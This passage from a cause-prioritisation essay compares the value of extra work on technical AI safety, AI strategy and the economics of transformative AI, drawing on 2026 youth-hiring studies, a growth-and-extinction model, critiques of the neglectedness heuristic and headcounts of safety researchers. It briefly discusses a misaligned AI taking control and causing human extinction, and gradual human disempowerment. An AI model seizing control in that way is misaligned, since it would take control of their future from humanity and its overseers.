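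Some researchers doubt that much hard technical work remains. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, long-term technical research is worth less, however few people do it. They are optimistic partly because models have improved gradually, giving developers many chances to correct mistakes. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Lindsey's report of poor generalisation is a reason to agree, because correcting a model in one situation is a poor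 safeguard if the correction does not carry over to others.

### Which technical work the argument applies to

The argument that others will fund technical safety work is most convincing for work that a company needs in order to sell its current models. This includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, stopping agents from taking harmful actions on a customer's behalf, detecting misuse and keeping hackers out. A philanthropist who pays for more of this work may largely be saving the company money.

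Companies now want interpretability and monitoring tools that detect misbehaviour in present models, so an outside team building a slightly better one may find that a company produces its own within months. Outsiders can still add a good deal by pursuing methods that companies have dropped. They can also evaluate models independently, which a developer cannot do for itself however much it spends. An outside evaluation that reveals a serious problem can also push the developer to do more safety work.

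The argument has little force against research on methods that would still work for AI far more capable than today's, if current methods will not be enough. The same is true of research on how AI could cause vast amounts of suffering, the question that mattered most to Baumann and one on which he expected fewer people to work. It is also true of research on how to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Some of that work is technical, but it does little to help a company sell its models. For any project, a funder can ask whether a leading company would probably produce much the same result in the next few months without the grant.

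## The case that economists and social scientists are studying a different question

Tomasik's argument counts everyone who follows economic and social trends as at least partly a competitor of anyone who wants to study an AI takeoff. Another view is that these people are numerous and many now study AI, but few study transformative AI. The rest mostly want to know what AI has done to jobs so far. If their findings reveal little about an economy in which machines do most of the work, research on AI and jobs could be crowded while research on that economy remains badly neglected.

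### What the labour studies of 2026 measure

Many of these researchers are asking whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment up to June 2026 using the payroll company ADP's records on millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of a job AI could do or speed up, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

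Their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, gives the changes since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, up from a 15% shortfall in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economy showed no widespread job losses.

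Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. This suggests that AI contributed, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The gap shrinks once they account for education. Some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

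*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap was 20.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 among workers over 50. Fewer young people were also leaving permanent jobs, so staff turnover slowed without firms shrinking much.

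The French economists also studied about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which reported using AI intensively. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), youth hiring had been weaker at these firms than at the others, but their total employment had not fallen significantly by comparison. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring patterns had begun to diverge, so the economists could not establish that AI was the cause.

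Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion from labour force surveys covering 2006 to August 2026. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, the rate fell from 3.2% to 3% over the same period. Hiring therefore weakened more where AI was least likely to be responsible. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to American tariffs, swings in immigration and over-hiring of programmers during the pandemic as other possible explanations.

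European results conflict in a similar way. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall since 2022 in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and classified occupations by how much workers actually use AI. It found that hiring had slowed by similar proportions for younger and older workers.

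These studies differ in the ages they cover, whether they count jobs or new hires, and how they measure exposure, so labour economists still have something to sort out. But a newcomer would be adding to work that at least five institutions published on nearly the same question between August and November 2026.

### What a comparison between occupations leaves out

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a design that several prominent studies share. Researchers combine a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, or use of it, with recent employment data. To interpret the result as an effect of AI, they have to assume that the more exposed occupations would otherwise have grown like the less exposed ones. This is a sensible way to study a technology that affects some jobs much more than others, but if AI could do almost every job, there would be no unaffected group for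 comparison.

Even today, the gap in employment between more and less exposed jobs is a poor measure of AI's total effect. A shortfall of 19% could mean that employment in exposed jobs fell by 19% while other employment stayed the same, or that it stayed the same while other employment grew by 23%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish the separate changes, which show that their result lies between these extremes. But readers can't tell from those figures how many of the young people in less exposed jobs would have taken an exposed one if employers had been hiring. A displaced worker who takes a less exposed job widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other.

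Economic research on transformative AI is about the economy as a whole. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek survey the technology's possible effects on growth and pay. They deliberately concentrate on the long run instead of the transition, although a government trying to prevent an arms race or a collapse in tax revenue would need to know about the transition.

Other questions are about power. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide to choosing research topics, asks whether AI could produce something like the "resource curse". In some countries, a small elite lives off oil or minerals and needs little work from the rest of the population, which weakens their claim to a say in politics. A government or company that drew its income from AI might be in the same position. The guide also asks at what point market concentration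 lets firms capture politics permanently, and how poor countries could catch up if cheap labour stopped being an advantage. Data on hiring since 2022 can't settle these questions, because the conditions they describe have not yet arisen.

### How much guidance economists have given

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, has reviewed seven books by social scientists on the economics of AI, published over a dozen years. The blog post *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025) quotes his reason for choosing books, which is that research articles construct a literature and books summarise it. The seven books should therefore give a fair picture of what the profession thought it had learned.

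Bryan found a good deal of value in them. They explain AI as a way of making prediction cheap, treat data as an economic asset, and show why firms struggle to adopt the technology. But they offer "little guidance" on the transformative scenarios that many AI researchers consider plausible. He thought policymakers still lacked rigorous advice on rapid job turnover, much faster science, a shift of income from workers to owners of capital, and existential risk.

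Joel Becker left academic economics and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Economists, mobilize*, he calls the field "shallow" and thinks economists could make important contributions quickly. He thinks the most important questions are how soon AI will greatly speed up AI research, whether and how soon something like superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about it. He calls applied studies of "yesterday's AI" "very much not first-order". He considers even research on jobs and the spread of AI central only where it bears on the productive capacity that AI companies may soon control.

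Neither piece contains a count of researchers. Books are slow to write, and some of Bryan's seven probably describe the AI of several years ago. Becker wants economists to work on the problems his own organisation studies, so he has an interest in calling those problems neglected. But he criticises METR just as harshly, saying that its work falls "embarrassingly short" of what the subject needs and that groups like it leave some of the most basic questions unanswered because they have too few people.

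The gap has probably narrowed a little. Besides the conference volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has published 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI (Project Liberty, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*). The lab also produced the payroll study, so its staff evidently see value in both kinds of work, but two collections are a modest start on such a large subject.

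### Why economists study the past

A common explanation for the gap is that careers in economics depend on publishing in a few leading journals, which favour studies of things that have already happened. The blog post *Sci-fi economics* (2024) describes the "publishable unit" in economics as a retrospective analysis of an experiment or policy change. Economists prize clean identification, meaning a comparison that isolates the effect of one cause. They can make such a comparison when a company gives an AI tool to some of its staff before others, but not for an economy run by machines, which nobody has observed.

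The post's example is "Generative AI at Work", a well-regarded study of call-centre staff who were given an early language model. Less skilled workers gained more in productivity than skilled ones, and customers were more satisfied. By 2024, when the post appeared, the best models were far stronger than the one in the study, and full automation of customer service looked more likely than a tool that helped the staff. Applying the finding to later years requires temporal validity, the assumption that the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways. When a technology changes this fast, a correct result can be out of date before it is published.

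Journals prefer retrospective studies because other researchers can check them against the data. A scenario for 2040 is much harder to refute, but some forward-looking work can also be checked. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of which tasks AI will affect with estimates of how much productivity will rise in each. The post *Sci-fi economics* disagrees with his model and conclusions, but praises him for stating his assumptions and producing a number that events can prove wrong.

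Research on extreme outcomes may be even harder to publish. The guide for economists suggests that journals could resist models that end in human extinction, because economists like to study trade-offs and extinction leaves none to study. Reputation also matters. Becker has heard tenured professors at leading departments agree with him in private, and he urges economists to accept that colleagues may think they are cranks. He hopes that if a few speak openly, others who already agree will follow.

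These are the opinions of people who know the profession, and none of them measured how often journals reject such papers. Journals also can't be the whole explanation. Economists at Statistics Canada or the Banque de France depend less on publishing in them than young academics do, yet they study the same recent hiring data because their institutions have a duty to monitor the present economy. If both explanations are right, adding more economists will not by itself produce much work on transformative AI, because most newcomers would face the same incentives.

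### A model of growth and extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show what economics can contribute when it does address transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction. They consider how full automation would affect growth, and then how much risk a society should accept to get it.

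The growth argument depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when production needs both inputs and high when one can stand in for the other. In a standard model with K units of capital (machines, including computers) and L units of labour, and with equal weights on the two, output is

Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r),

where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Suppose there are 100 units of each, so that output is also 100, and capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays the same. If the elasticity is ½, output rises to only 198, and no amount of further capital can take it past 200, because there are too few people to work with the machines. If the elasticity is 2, output rises to 3,025 and keeps climbing almost in proportion to capital.

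In the first case, lasting growth requires technology that makes each worker more productive. In the second, an economy can keep growing just by building more machines, if substitution is easy enough. The threshold depends on the model and may be somewhat above an elasticity of 1. Growiec and Prettner expect that after full automation the growth rate could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. At 25%, an economy doubles in about three years. They assume that shortages of energy and other hardware will not limit growth.

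They then compare a future of abundance under a well-aligned AI with futures in which a misaligned one takes control and humanity dies out, either at once or later. An imaginary planner chooses on everyone's behalf. The choice depends on whether there is a limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people. As an invented example, let a future without transformative AI be worth 80, a future of abundance 100 and extinction 0. If p is the probability of extinction, developing the AI is worthwhile only if

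(1 − p) × 100 > 80,

which means that p must be below 20%. If abundance were worth 800 instead, the planner would accept any risk below 90%.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with what they consider a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if some risk remained. Abundance can outweigh that risk only if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety. They conclude that the world invests far too little in safety and alignment research.

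The model can't be used to estimate how large the risk is, and the estimates by prominent AI researchers that Growiec and Prettner cite run from 0% to almost 100%. They also assume that a single AI would eventually dominate and that people could never regain control, which many economists would dispute. The result does show why two people who accept the same probability of disaster can still reach opposite decisions if they value great wealth differently. It also provides an economic argument for spending more in total on technical safety work, but the model does not compare the value of an extra alignment researcher with that of an extra economist.

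### Doubts about building up the field

Some people who take transformative AI seriously are unenthusiastic about research on its economics. One participant in an online discussion among effective altruists called the field overrated. This writer thought that economics has some useful ideas but inclines people to expect ordinary effects from AI, and that most economists seem to have expected slower progress than has occurred. The writer also argued that building an academic field takes years and would have been more worthwhile five years earlier. The writer preferred projects that combine economics with other disciplines, and thought that historical studies of coups, for example, might be more useful for understanding who could seize power with AI.

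The complaint about forecasting has some support within economics. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by economists who expect AI to matter a great deal, admits at the start that their profession has "a poor track record of predicting the future". It adds that Silicon Valley has its own history of excitement followed by disappointment.

Becker also expects very rapid progress, but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants economists to respond to AI as urgently as they did to the COVID-19 pandemic, when many dropped their existing work. Each could be right about a different investment. A new doctoral programme would produce its first graduates in perhaps five years, which is too late if AI transforms the economy before then. An experienced economist who changes subject next month could finish a paper within a year. Becker admits that some of the papers rushed out during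 the pandemic "weren't great".

Research on the economic and social effects of AI seems to have a broader purpose than another participant in the discussion allowed. They argued that the field matters only if AI is powerful enough to transform the economy but neither kills everyone nor creates such abundance that economics hardly matters, and guessed the probability of this at around 20%. But Growiec and Prettner's paper is largely about extinction, and it is meant to inform decisions people would make beforehand. Work on how competition between companies weakens their incentives for safety would also be most valuable if extinction were a serious possibility.

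Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, object to separating the two questions. They argue that AI safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk, and pay too little attention to how generative AI is affecting people's livelihoods. Their evidence includes a study that found a 21% drop in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release. They recommend support for displaced workers, payment to the creators whose work developers use as training data, and wider participation in AI policy.

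Their strongest reason for treating jobs as a safety issue comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' research on gradual disempowerment. On that account, the loss of entry-level jobs could be an early stage of a process that ends with humanity losing control. Job losses now and loss of control later would then be parts of one problem, and an economist measuring youth hiring would already be working on it.

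This is plausible, but a graduate who cannot find a job as an accountant still votes, pays tax and can usually find other work. The political danger becomes acute when AI can replace nearly everyone, and we can learn little from the hiring data about how governments would behave then. Hazra and colleagues may also be right that AI safety researchers neglect the future of work, but labour economists, central banks and statistical agencies study it a great deal. Any estimate of where one more researcher would add most should count their work too.

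### What carries over from ordinary labour research

The two kinds of research are still connected. The guide for economists lists Manning and Aguirre's paper, on how well today's workers could adapt to losing their jobs, as relevant to gradual disempowerment. The guide also describes a less direct connection, in which AI's effect on growth affects inequality, inequality affects how people vote, and votes affect what regulation leaders adopt. Regulation then affects the race between AI companies, and so the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But each step is uncertain, so a better estimate of AI's effect on growth may do little to improve estimates of that risk.

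Some findings bear directly on models of transformative AI, in which growth depends on whether machines replace people or work alongside them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have begun to observe where each is happening. Employment has weakened for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, while it has grown for experienced workers in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice. A theorist could use this to judge which tasks would hold back an automated economy the longest. But these patterns may not last, since the next generation of AI may be much better at learning from practice.

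Data and measuring tools may carry over better than the findings. The Stanford laboratory plans to update its main results every month, which would help to detect a sudden acceleration. Others could repeat the French team's measure. According to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, for a later note on who holds the exposed jobs, the team had AI agents score 16,740 work skills by how well the generative AI of April 2026 could perform each one alone. The economists then lowered the scores for tasks that need experience or human contact. On a scale of 0 to 100, accounting staff scored 99 and childminders 1. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show how quickly AI is moving into the remaining jobs, although the scores depend on an AI's judgement of what AI can do.

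Economists' experimental methods can also be used to study AI development. Becker's list of urgent projects includes randomised trials of how much AI speeds up real technical work, and surveys that follow the productivity of the same technical workers over time. Labour economists know how to run both. A company can use such a trial on call-centre staff to decide whether to buy a tool, and the same kind of trial on AI researchers helps to show how close AI is to accelerating its own development.

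Labour economics' most useful contribution may be its researchers. Brynjolfsson works on both questions, and Becker notes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of advanced AI are former academic economists or people who might have become one. But an economist who could study transformative AI contributes nothing to that subject during a year spent on youth hiring. If publication incentives are what stops such economists from switching, paying an established one to change subject for a year could achieve more, and sooner, than training a new one.

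## The case that counting people is a poor guide to where effort is worth most

Tomasik, Baumann and the economists who want more work on transformative AI disagree about whom to count, but they all treat a large workforce as a reason to work elsewhere. Some critics think the number of people in an area is weak evidence of how much one more person would add. If they are right, the fact that AI strategy research has fewer people than labour economics is a poor reason to choose it. Most of these critics were comparing causes such as climate change and animal welfare, but their arguments apply to any pair of areas.

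### Why an area is empty

Under the rule that the next person adds w/R, a small field has an advantage only if its weight w is not also small. Suppose everyone who chose a field before you shared your values, knew as much as you do and wanted to add as much as possible. They would have kept joining whichever field had the highest marginal return until the returns were equal across all occupied fields. A field of 10,000 people would then have 100 times the weight of a field of 100. You would gain nothing by picking the smaller one, and you would do worse by picking a field with nobody in it.

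Real researchers don't calculate this carefully, but their choices may still contain some information. Suppose 1,000 people work on technical safety and 100 on AI strategy, and you give the two areas equal weight. By the rule, the next person adds ten times as much in strategy as in technical safety. But if the technical researchers know something you don't, and their field deserves three times the weight, strategy's advantage shrinks to about 3.3 times, and at ten times the weight it disappears.

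The reason so few people work in an area therefore matters. According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, the heuristic applies only when the cause of the neglect is independent of how relevant and tractable the problem is.

A difference in values can be a cause of this kind. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2014, quantifies the effect. Suppose you care ten times as much about animal suffering as society does, and society spends its money sensibly by its own standards. Its last dollar on animals then does about as much good by those standards as its last dollar on anything else, but ten times as much by yours. More generally, if you care K times as much about something as society does, you should expect about K times the return from it, other things being equal.

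The relevant comparison is with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause but still funds it. If enthusiasts already fund the work, K may be close to 1 even if the average voter is indifferent. The result also applies only to opportunities that society almost takes, so one that nobody has seriously considered could be arbitrarily bad.

Someone who cares unusually strongly about people living centuries from now therefore has a good reason to prefer AI strategy research to another study of youth hiring. This reason helps much less in choosing between strategy and technical safety, because people with the same concern already fund both. It does apply to Tomasik's two highest-scoring projects, which reflect his unusual concern with preventing suffering.

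AI strategy research seems to be a small field for both good and bad reasons. Leading journals prefer studies of the past, which keeps economists away regardless of the work's value and favours a newcomer who doesn't need those journals. People also stay away because conclusions about systems that do not exist are hard to check, and a newcomer would find this just as hard.

A defender of headcounts can reply that most people choose their work too haphazardly for their choices to reveal much. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that attacks the heuristic, reports that only 4 of the 76 UK animal charities listed on Wikipedia appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists would consider by far the most important problem such charities could work on. The defender can also accept the objection and lower w wherever others seem to know of an obstacle. AI strategy is a small enough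 field that a newcomer could ask a good share of its researchers about obstacles within a month.

### Work that pays only above a certain size

A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has majority support. A survey of how firms use AI has little value if it covers only forty of them, and a research community needs enough members to check one another's work. In these cases the tenth person can add more than the first, so an empty area is a bad place to work alone.

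Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, says he came to this view through work on animal welfare, where he had seen it as an advantage that almost nobody was working on baitfish or on rodents fed to pet snakes. Whoever starts on such a problem has to build knowledge from scratch, run an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Somebody who wants to expand suicide hotlines, by contrast, can learn from people who already run them. Šimčikas considers this only a minor argument against new causes, because finding out how promising they are is valuable too.

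Feng thinks diminishing returns are most likely when each piece of work stands alone, as with bed nets against malaria, and less likely when one investment makes others more useful, as with solar power. Global investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar panels still generate only about 7% of the world's electricity. More money would also help pay for storage and charging stations, which would make existing panels more valuable. This is a good reason to think solar power can absorb more investment, but a weaker reason for a philanthropist to provide it, since governments and private investors are already keen to.

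The abolition of slavery is another example. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) attributes it to mass mobilisation and broad coalitions, such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. But abolition is a single success, and it is hard to tell from the outcome how much any one supporter added, or whether early supporters added more than late ones.

*Against neglectedness* extends the argument to what it calls clustered value problems, where work does little good until the last step is complete. Examples include eliminating a disease and developing a vaccine. Alignment would be another if an almost-aligned superintelligence were as dangerous as an unaligned one. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally. The size of the technical field would then be no reason to avoid joining it.

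The defender answers that nobody knows how much work is needed. If the number of people required is equally likely to fall within each of the ten doublings between 1 and 1,024, then, judged before any work is done, going from 1 person to 2 adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 512 to 1,024 adds the same ten points, or about 0.02 per person. Returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the work is all or nothing. If instead every number from 1 to 1,000 were equally likely, each person would add 0.1 points and returns would be constant. The defender therefore needs Cotton-Barratt's assumption that we are unsure of a problem's difficulty by several orders of magnitude, which seems fair for alignment but less so for a vote in a parliament of known size.

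A more formal defence is that the three-factor framework never required diminishing returns. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) points out that the curve relating effort to progress can take any shape, including one with a threshold, but concedes that we rarely know its exact shape in practice.

How much somebody can contribute also matters, as commenters on Šimčikas's essay noted. A graduate who enters an empty area alone may never get through the initial groundwork, while a foundation that pays for twenty researchers at once might. In AI strategy research, at least on the economic side, the remaining groundwork is probably modest, because economists can adapt existing growth models and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published a research agenda. Someone campaigning for an AI liability law is much more likely to find that effort below some minimum achieves little.

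### Dividing by what other people have done

*Against neglectedness* objects that the neglectedness factor, which is measured as a percentage increase in effort, makes your contribution depend on what strangers did before you. If you give $100 to a malaria charity that has received $100,000, you increase its resources by 0.1%. If you give $200 after it has received $1 million, you increase them by only 0.02%, so the factor is a fifth as large even though your gift is twice as large.

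80,000 Hours' answer to an early draft was that tractability is an elasticity, the percentage of a problem solved for each 1% increase in resources. This means that it changes too. Suppose every $100 solves one unit of the problem, however much money came before. In the first case 1% more resources is $1,000, which solves 10 units. In the second it is $10,000, which solves 100. Multiplying the two factors gives

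- $100 gift: 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit
- $200 gift: 0.02 × 100 = 2 units

which is correct. The error comes from leaving tractability at the same value in both cases, as people effectively do when they call a field crowded and look no further.

The essay also argues that, because the percentages cancel, one could replace them with anything, even the number of dragons in the fictional land of Westeros. That is true, but people can estimate the size of a field and have some idea of what a 1% increase might achieve. It is also fair for the result to depend on strangers, because the framework is meant to predict what you would add, and that depends on which problems other people have already solved.

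A better objection in the same essay is that a headcount adds together people who work against each other. Some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it. Even if their efforts cancelled out exactly, counting both groups would make climate change look less neglected. The same problem arises in AI policy, where a lobbyist who opposes a liability law and a campaigner who supports it would both count as working on how to govern AI.

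Counts also mislead when people draw an area's boundaries inconsistently. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (Lizka, 2025; a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) gives the example of a project to vaccinate 100 people. If the project is redefined to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom almost nobody can reach, its importance rises about a thousandfold while it remains just as neglected. Many people assume that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100. On that assumption the project now looks at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the original 100 people.

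Lizka warns that something similar can happen with "preparing for the intelligence explosion", if the importance of the area includes dividing up the resources of space but the headcount includes only a few specialists. MacAskill and Moorhouse's long list of challenges therefore doesn't by itself show that the next researcher would achieve a great deal. The remedy is to define the problem by the work being counted. Lizka still finds the framework useful for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, but interpretability and the politics of an AI takeoff don't fit that description well.

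### When one area makes the other more useful

The rule w/R leaves out how work in one area affects the value of work in another. A new method for testing AI systems may do little good if no government knows when to require it, and a treaty on AI is worth little if nobody can test the systems it covers. Economists call inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other.

In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, somebody from 80,000 Hours suggested multiplying the square root of a field's funding by the square root of its talent, so that extra money would raise the value of an extra person. The same formula can represent technical and strategic work. With T people on technical safety and S on strategy,

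progress = √T × √S.

The next technical researcher then adds about ½√(S/T), and the next strategy researcher about ½√(T/S).

| Technical researchers | Strategy researchers | Progress | Added by next technical researcher | Added by next strategy researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 300 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 400 | 0.125 | 2.0 |

Suppose 1,000 researchers are split between technical work and strategy, either 900 to 100 or 500 to 500. Counting everyone working on AI risk would make the two cases look equally crowded, but in this model the next person could add anything from 0.17 to 1.5 units, depending on the split and on which area they join. If the technical side grows from 900 to 1,600 while strategy stays at 100, the next strategy researcher's contribution rises from 1.5 to 2 units, whereas under the simple rule it would not change. So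 if this model is roughly right, companies that move more staff into safety make outside work on strategy more valuable.

The defender can fairly reply that with 900 people in technical safety and 100 in strategy, the next person adds nine times as much in strategy. This is the ratio w/R gives for two areas of equal weight, so counting people in each area separately still identifies the better one. But the model assumes that both kinds of work matter equally. If progress were T^0.9 × S^0.1 instead, the next person would add the same amount in either area, and 900 and 100 would be the ideal split. The formula also wrongly implies that technical research achieves nothing if nobody works on strategy.

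Progress in one area can also make work in another more valuable. *Replace Neglectedness* observes that as people reduce the risk of extinction, the expected number of future lives grows, which makes those lives a more important cause. Similarly, progress on alignment makes it more valuable to work on what happens after alignment succeeds. If technical work raises the chance that people keep control of AI from 50% to 90%, then work to stop a small group from seizing power with a controlled AI becomes 1.8 times as valuable, because it matters only if control succeeds.

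### Research that directs other research

Strategy researchers may also help technical researchers choose what to work on. If one finding made 900 technical researchers 1% more productive, it would be worth as much as nine extra researchers, and the benefit would grow as the technical field did. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson make a general case for strategy research, which they define as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as reducing existential risk. It comes after deciding what to value and before tactics research, which covers narrower questions such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI.

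Rozendal and colleagues argue that without a strategy, people act on unexamined assumptions, such as that they should tell influential people about anything that seems important. Approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching them badly, could make governments less likely to take a risk seriously. Rozendal and colleagues had a stake in this argument, since they wrote partly to explain why they were founding Convergence, a strategy research organisation. But they don't claim that strategy research always deserves priority. They expect its cumulative value to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while the questions are vague, speeds up as each answer leads to new questions, and slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. On such a curve, the next person adds most in the middle, when the field already has a fair number of people.

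Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought in 2017 that progress in AI strategy was still slow. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn wrote that the field was held back by a shortage of "disentanglement research", which turns large, confused questions into ones that other people can study. It was unclear, for instance, whether governments should want a national AI laboratory, or tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning. In Flynn's view, most work on putting policies into practice had to wait for better answers, so even a little progress on such questions could create useful work for dozens or hundreds of others.

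Flynn also thought that few people could do this research. The ability did not seem to go with other talents, and the only good predictor was having done such research before. Most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. A headcount would therefore have been misleading. The field was tiny, so the rule w/R implies a high return for the next person to join, but Flynn expected an enormous return from a rare few and very little from most.

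The defender can treat this as a matter of personal fit. 80,000 Hours assesses fit separately and thinks it can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. Flynn's post is also old and now labelled "No longer endorsed", and the bottleneck has probably eased since it was written. One coauthor of the paper on gradual disempowerment expects that a capable undergraduate can quickly make useful progress on the topic. If that is right, somebody has already done much of the untangling, which would put at least part of the field on the steeper section of Rozendal and colleagues' curve.

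The claim that strategy research multiplies the value of other people's work is harder to confirm. One commenter on Rozendal and colleagues' article asked what successful strategy research would look like, and saw few outstanding results. The research also has this effect only if technical researchers read the findings and change their plans, however many of them there are.

### Leverage instead of neglectedness

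MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, suggest a way to avoid treating a small headcount as a merit in itself. They start from the total amount of work needed to solve a problem, W₀, and the amount of progress that would count as a full solution, X₀. The ratio X₀/W₀ is the average progress per unit of work, and measures how easy the problem is overall. They then define

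leverage = progress from the next unit of work / (X₀/W₀).

Suppose a problem would take 1,000 person-years to solve, so the average person-year solves 0.1% of it. Leverage is 3 if the next person-year would solve 0.3%, and 0.5 if it would solve 0.05%. The marginal return is importance times overall easiness times leverage.

Under the older definitions, when returns are constant, each person who joins makes the problem look less neglected and, by the same proportion, more tractable, although nothing about the problem has changed. Leverage stays at 1 in that case. If there is a threshold, leverage starts below 1 and later rises above it. With logarithmic returns, it falls as the field grows. In the example of 1,000 person-years, it would be about 1.4 after 100 years of work and 0.3 after 500. A crowded field can also have high leverage, for instance because progress elsewhere has made its next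 result more useful. A hopeless field no longer rates higher for being empty, because the average reflects its difficulty.

However, leverage is much harder to estimate than a headcount. Estimating it requires comparing the next year of work with the average year of the whole task, including years that nobody has worked yet. W₀ is unknown for alignment, and the study of how AI affects society may have no full solution, although MacAskill and colleagues allow for a more limited benchmark. They also call the older definitions "perfectly sensible" and useful in many contexts. A funder without a good estimate of leverage may well fall back on counting people, but should then check whether returns in the area are likely to diminish at all.

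## How many people and how much money each area has

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety researchers. The available figures come from volunteers who go through staff pages, researchers who classify conference papers, and funders who publish their totals. They suggest that between 600 and 1,000 people worked on technical safety in 2025, and about 500 on AI governance and strategy, loosely defined. Economists now write about a thousand working papers a year that involve AI, but there seems to be no count of the people who write them, or of the few who study transformative AI.

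### Technical safety work

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed 67 active organisations and estimated that they had 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). The UK's AI Security Institute had the most, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

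McAleese's figures for companies are probably too low. He put OpenAI's safety staff at 15, but Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, told a court in May 2026 that about 200 people there work on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter's number includes teams that build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations, so much of the gap may come from his broader definition. A summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) puts the safety staff of four companies at about 373 people, or 3.4% of their employees. Using company figures of that size would raise McAleese's total to roughly 900.

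Two other estimates are close to this. One reader noticed that McAleese's 2025 count gave higher figures for past years than his 2022 count, as if he kept finding people who had been in the field for years. The reader suggested that the latest total might be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000.

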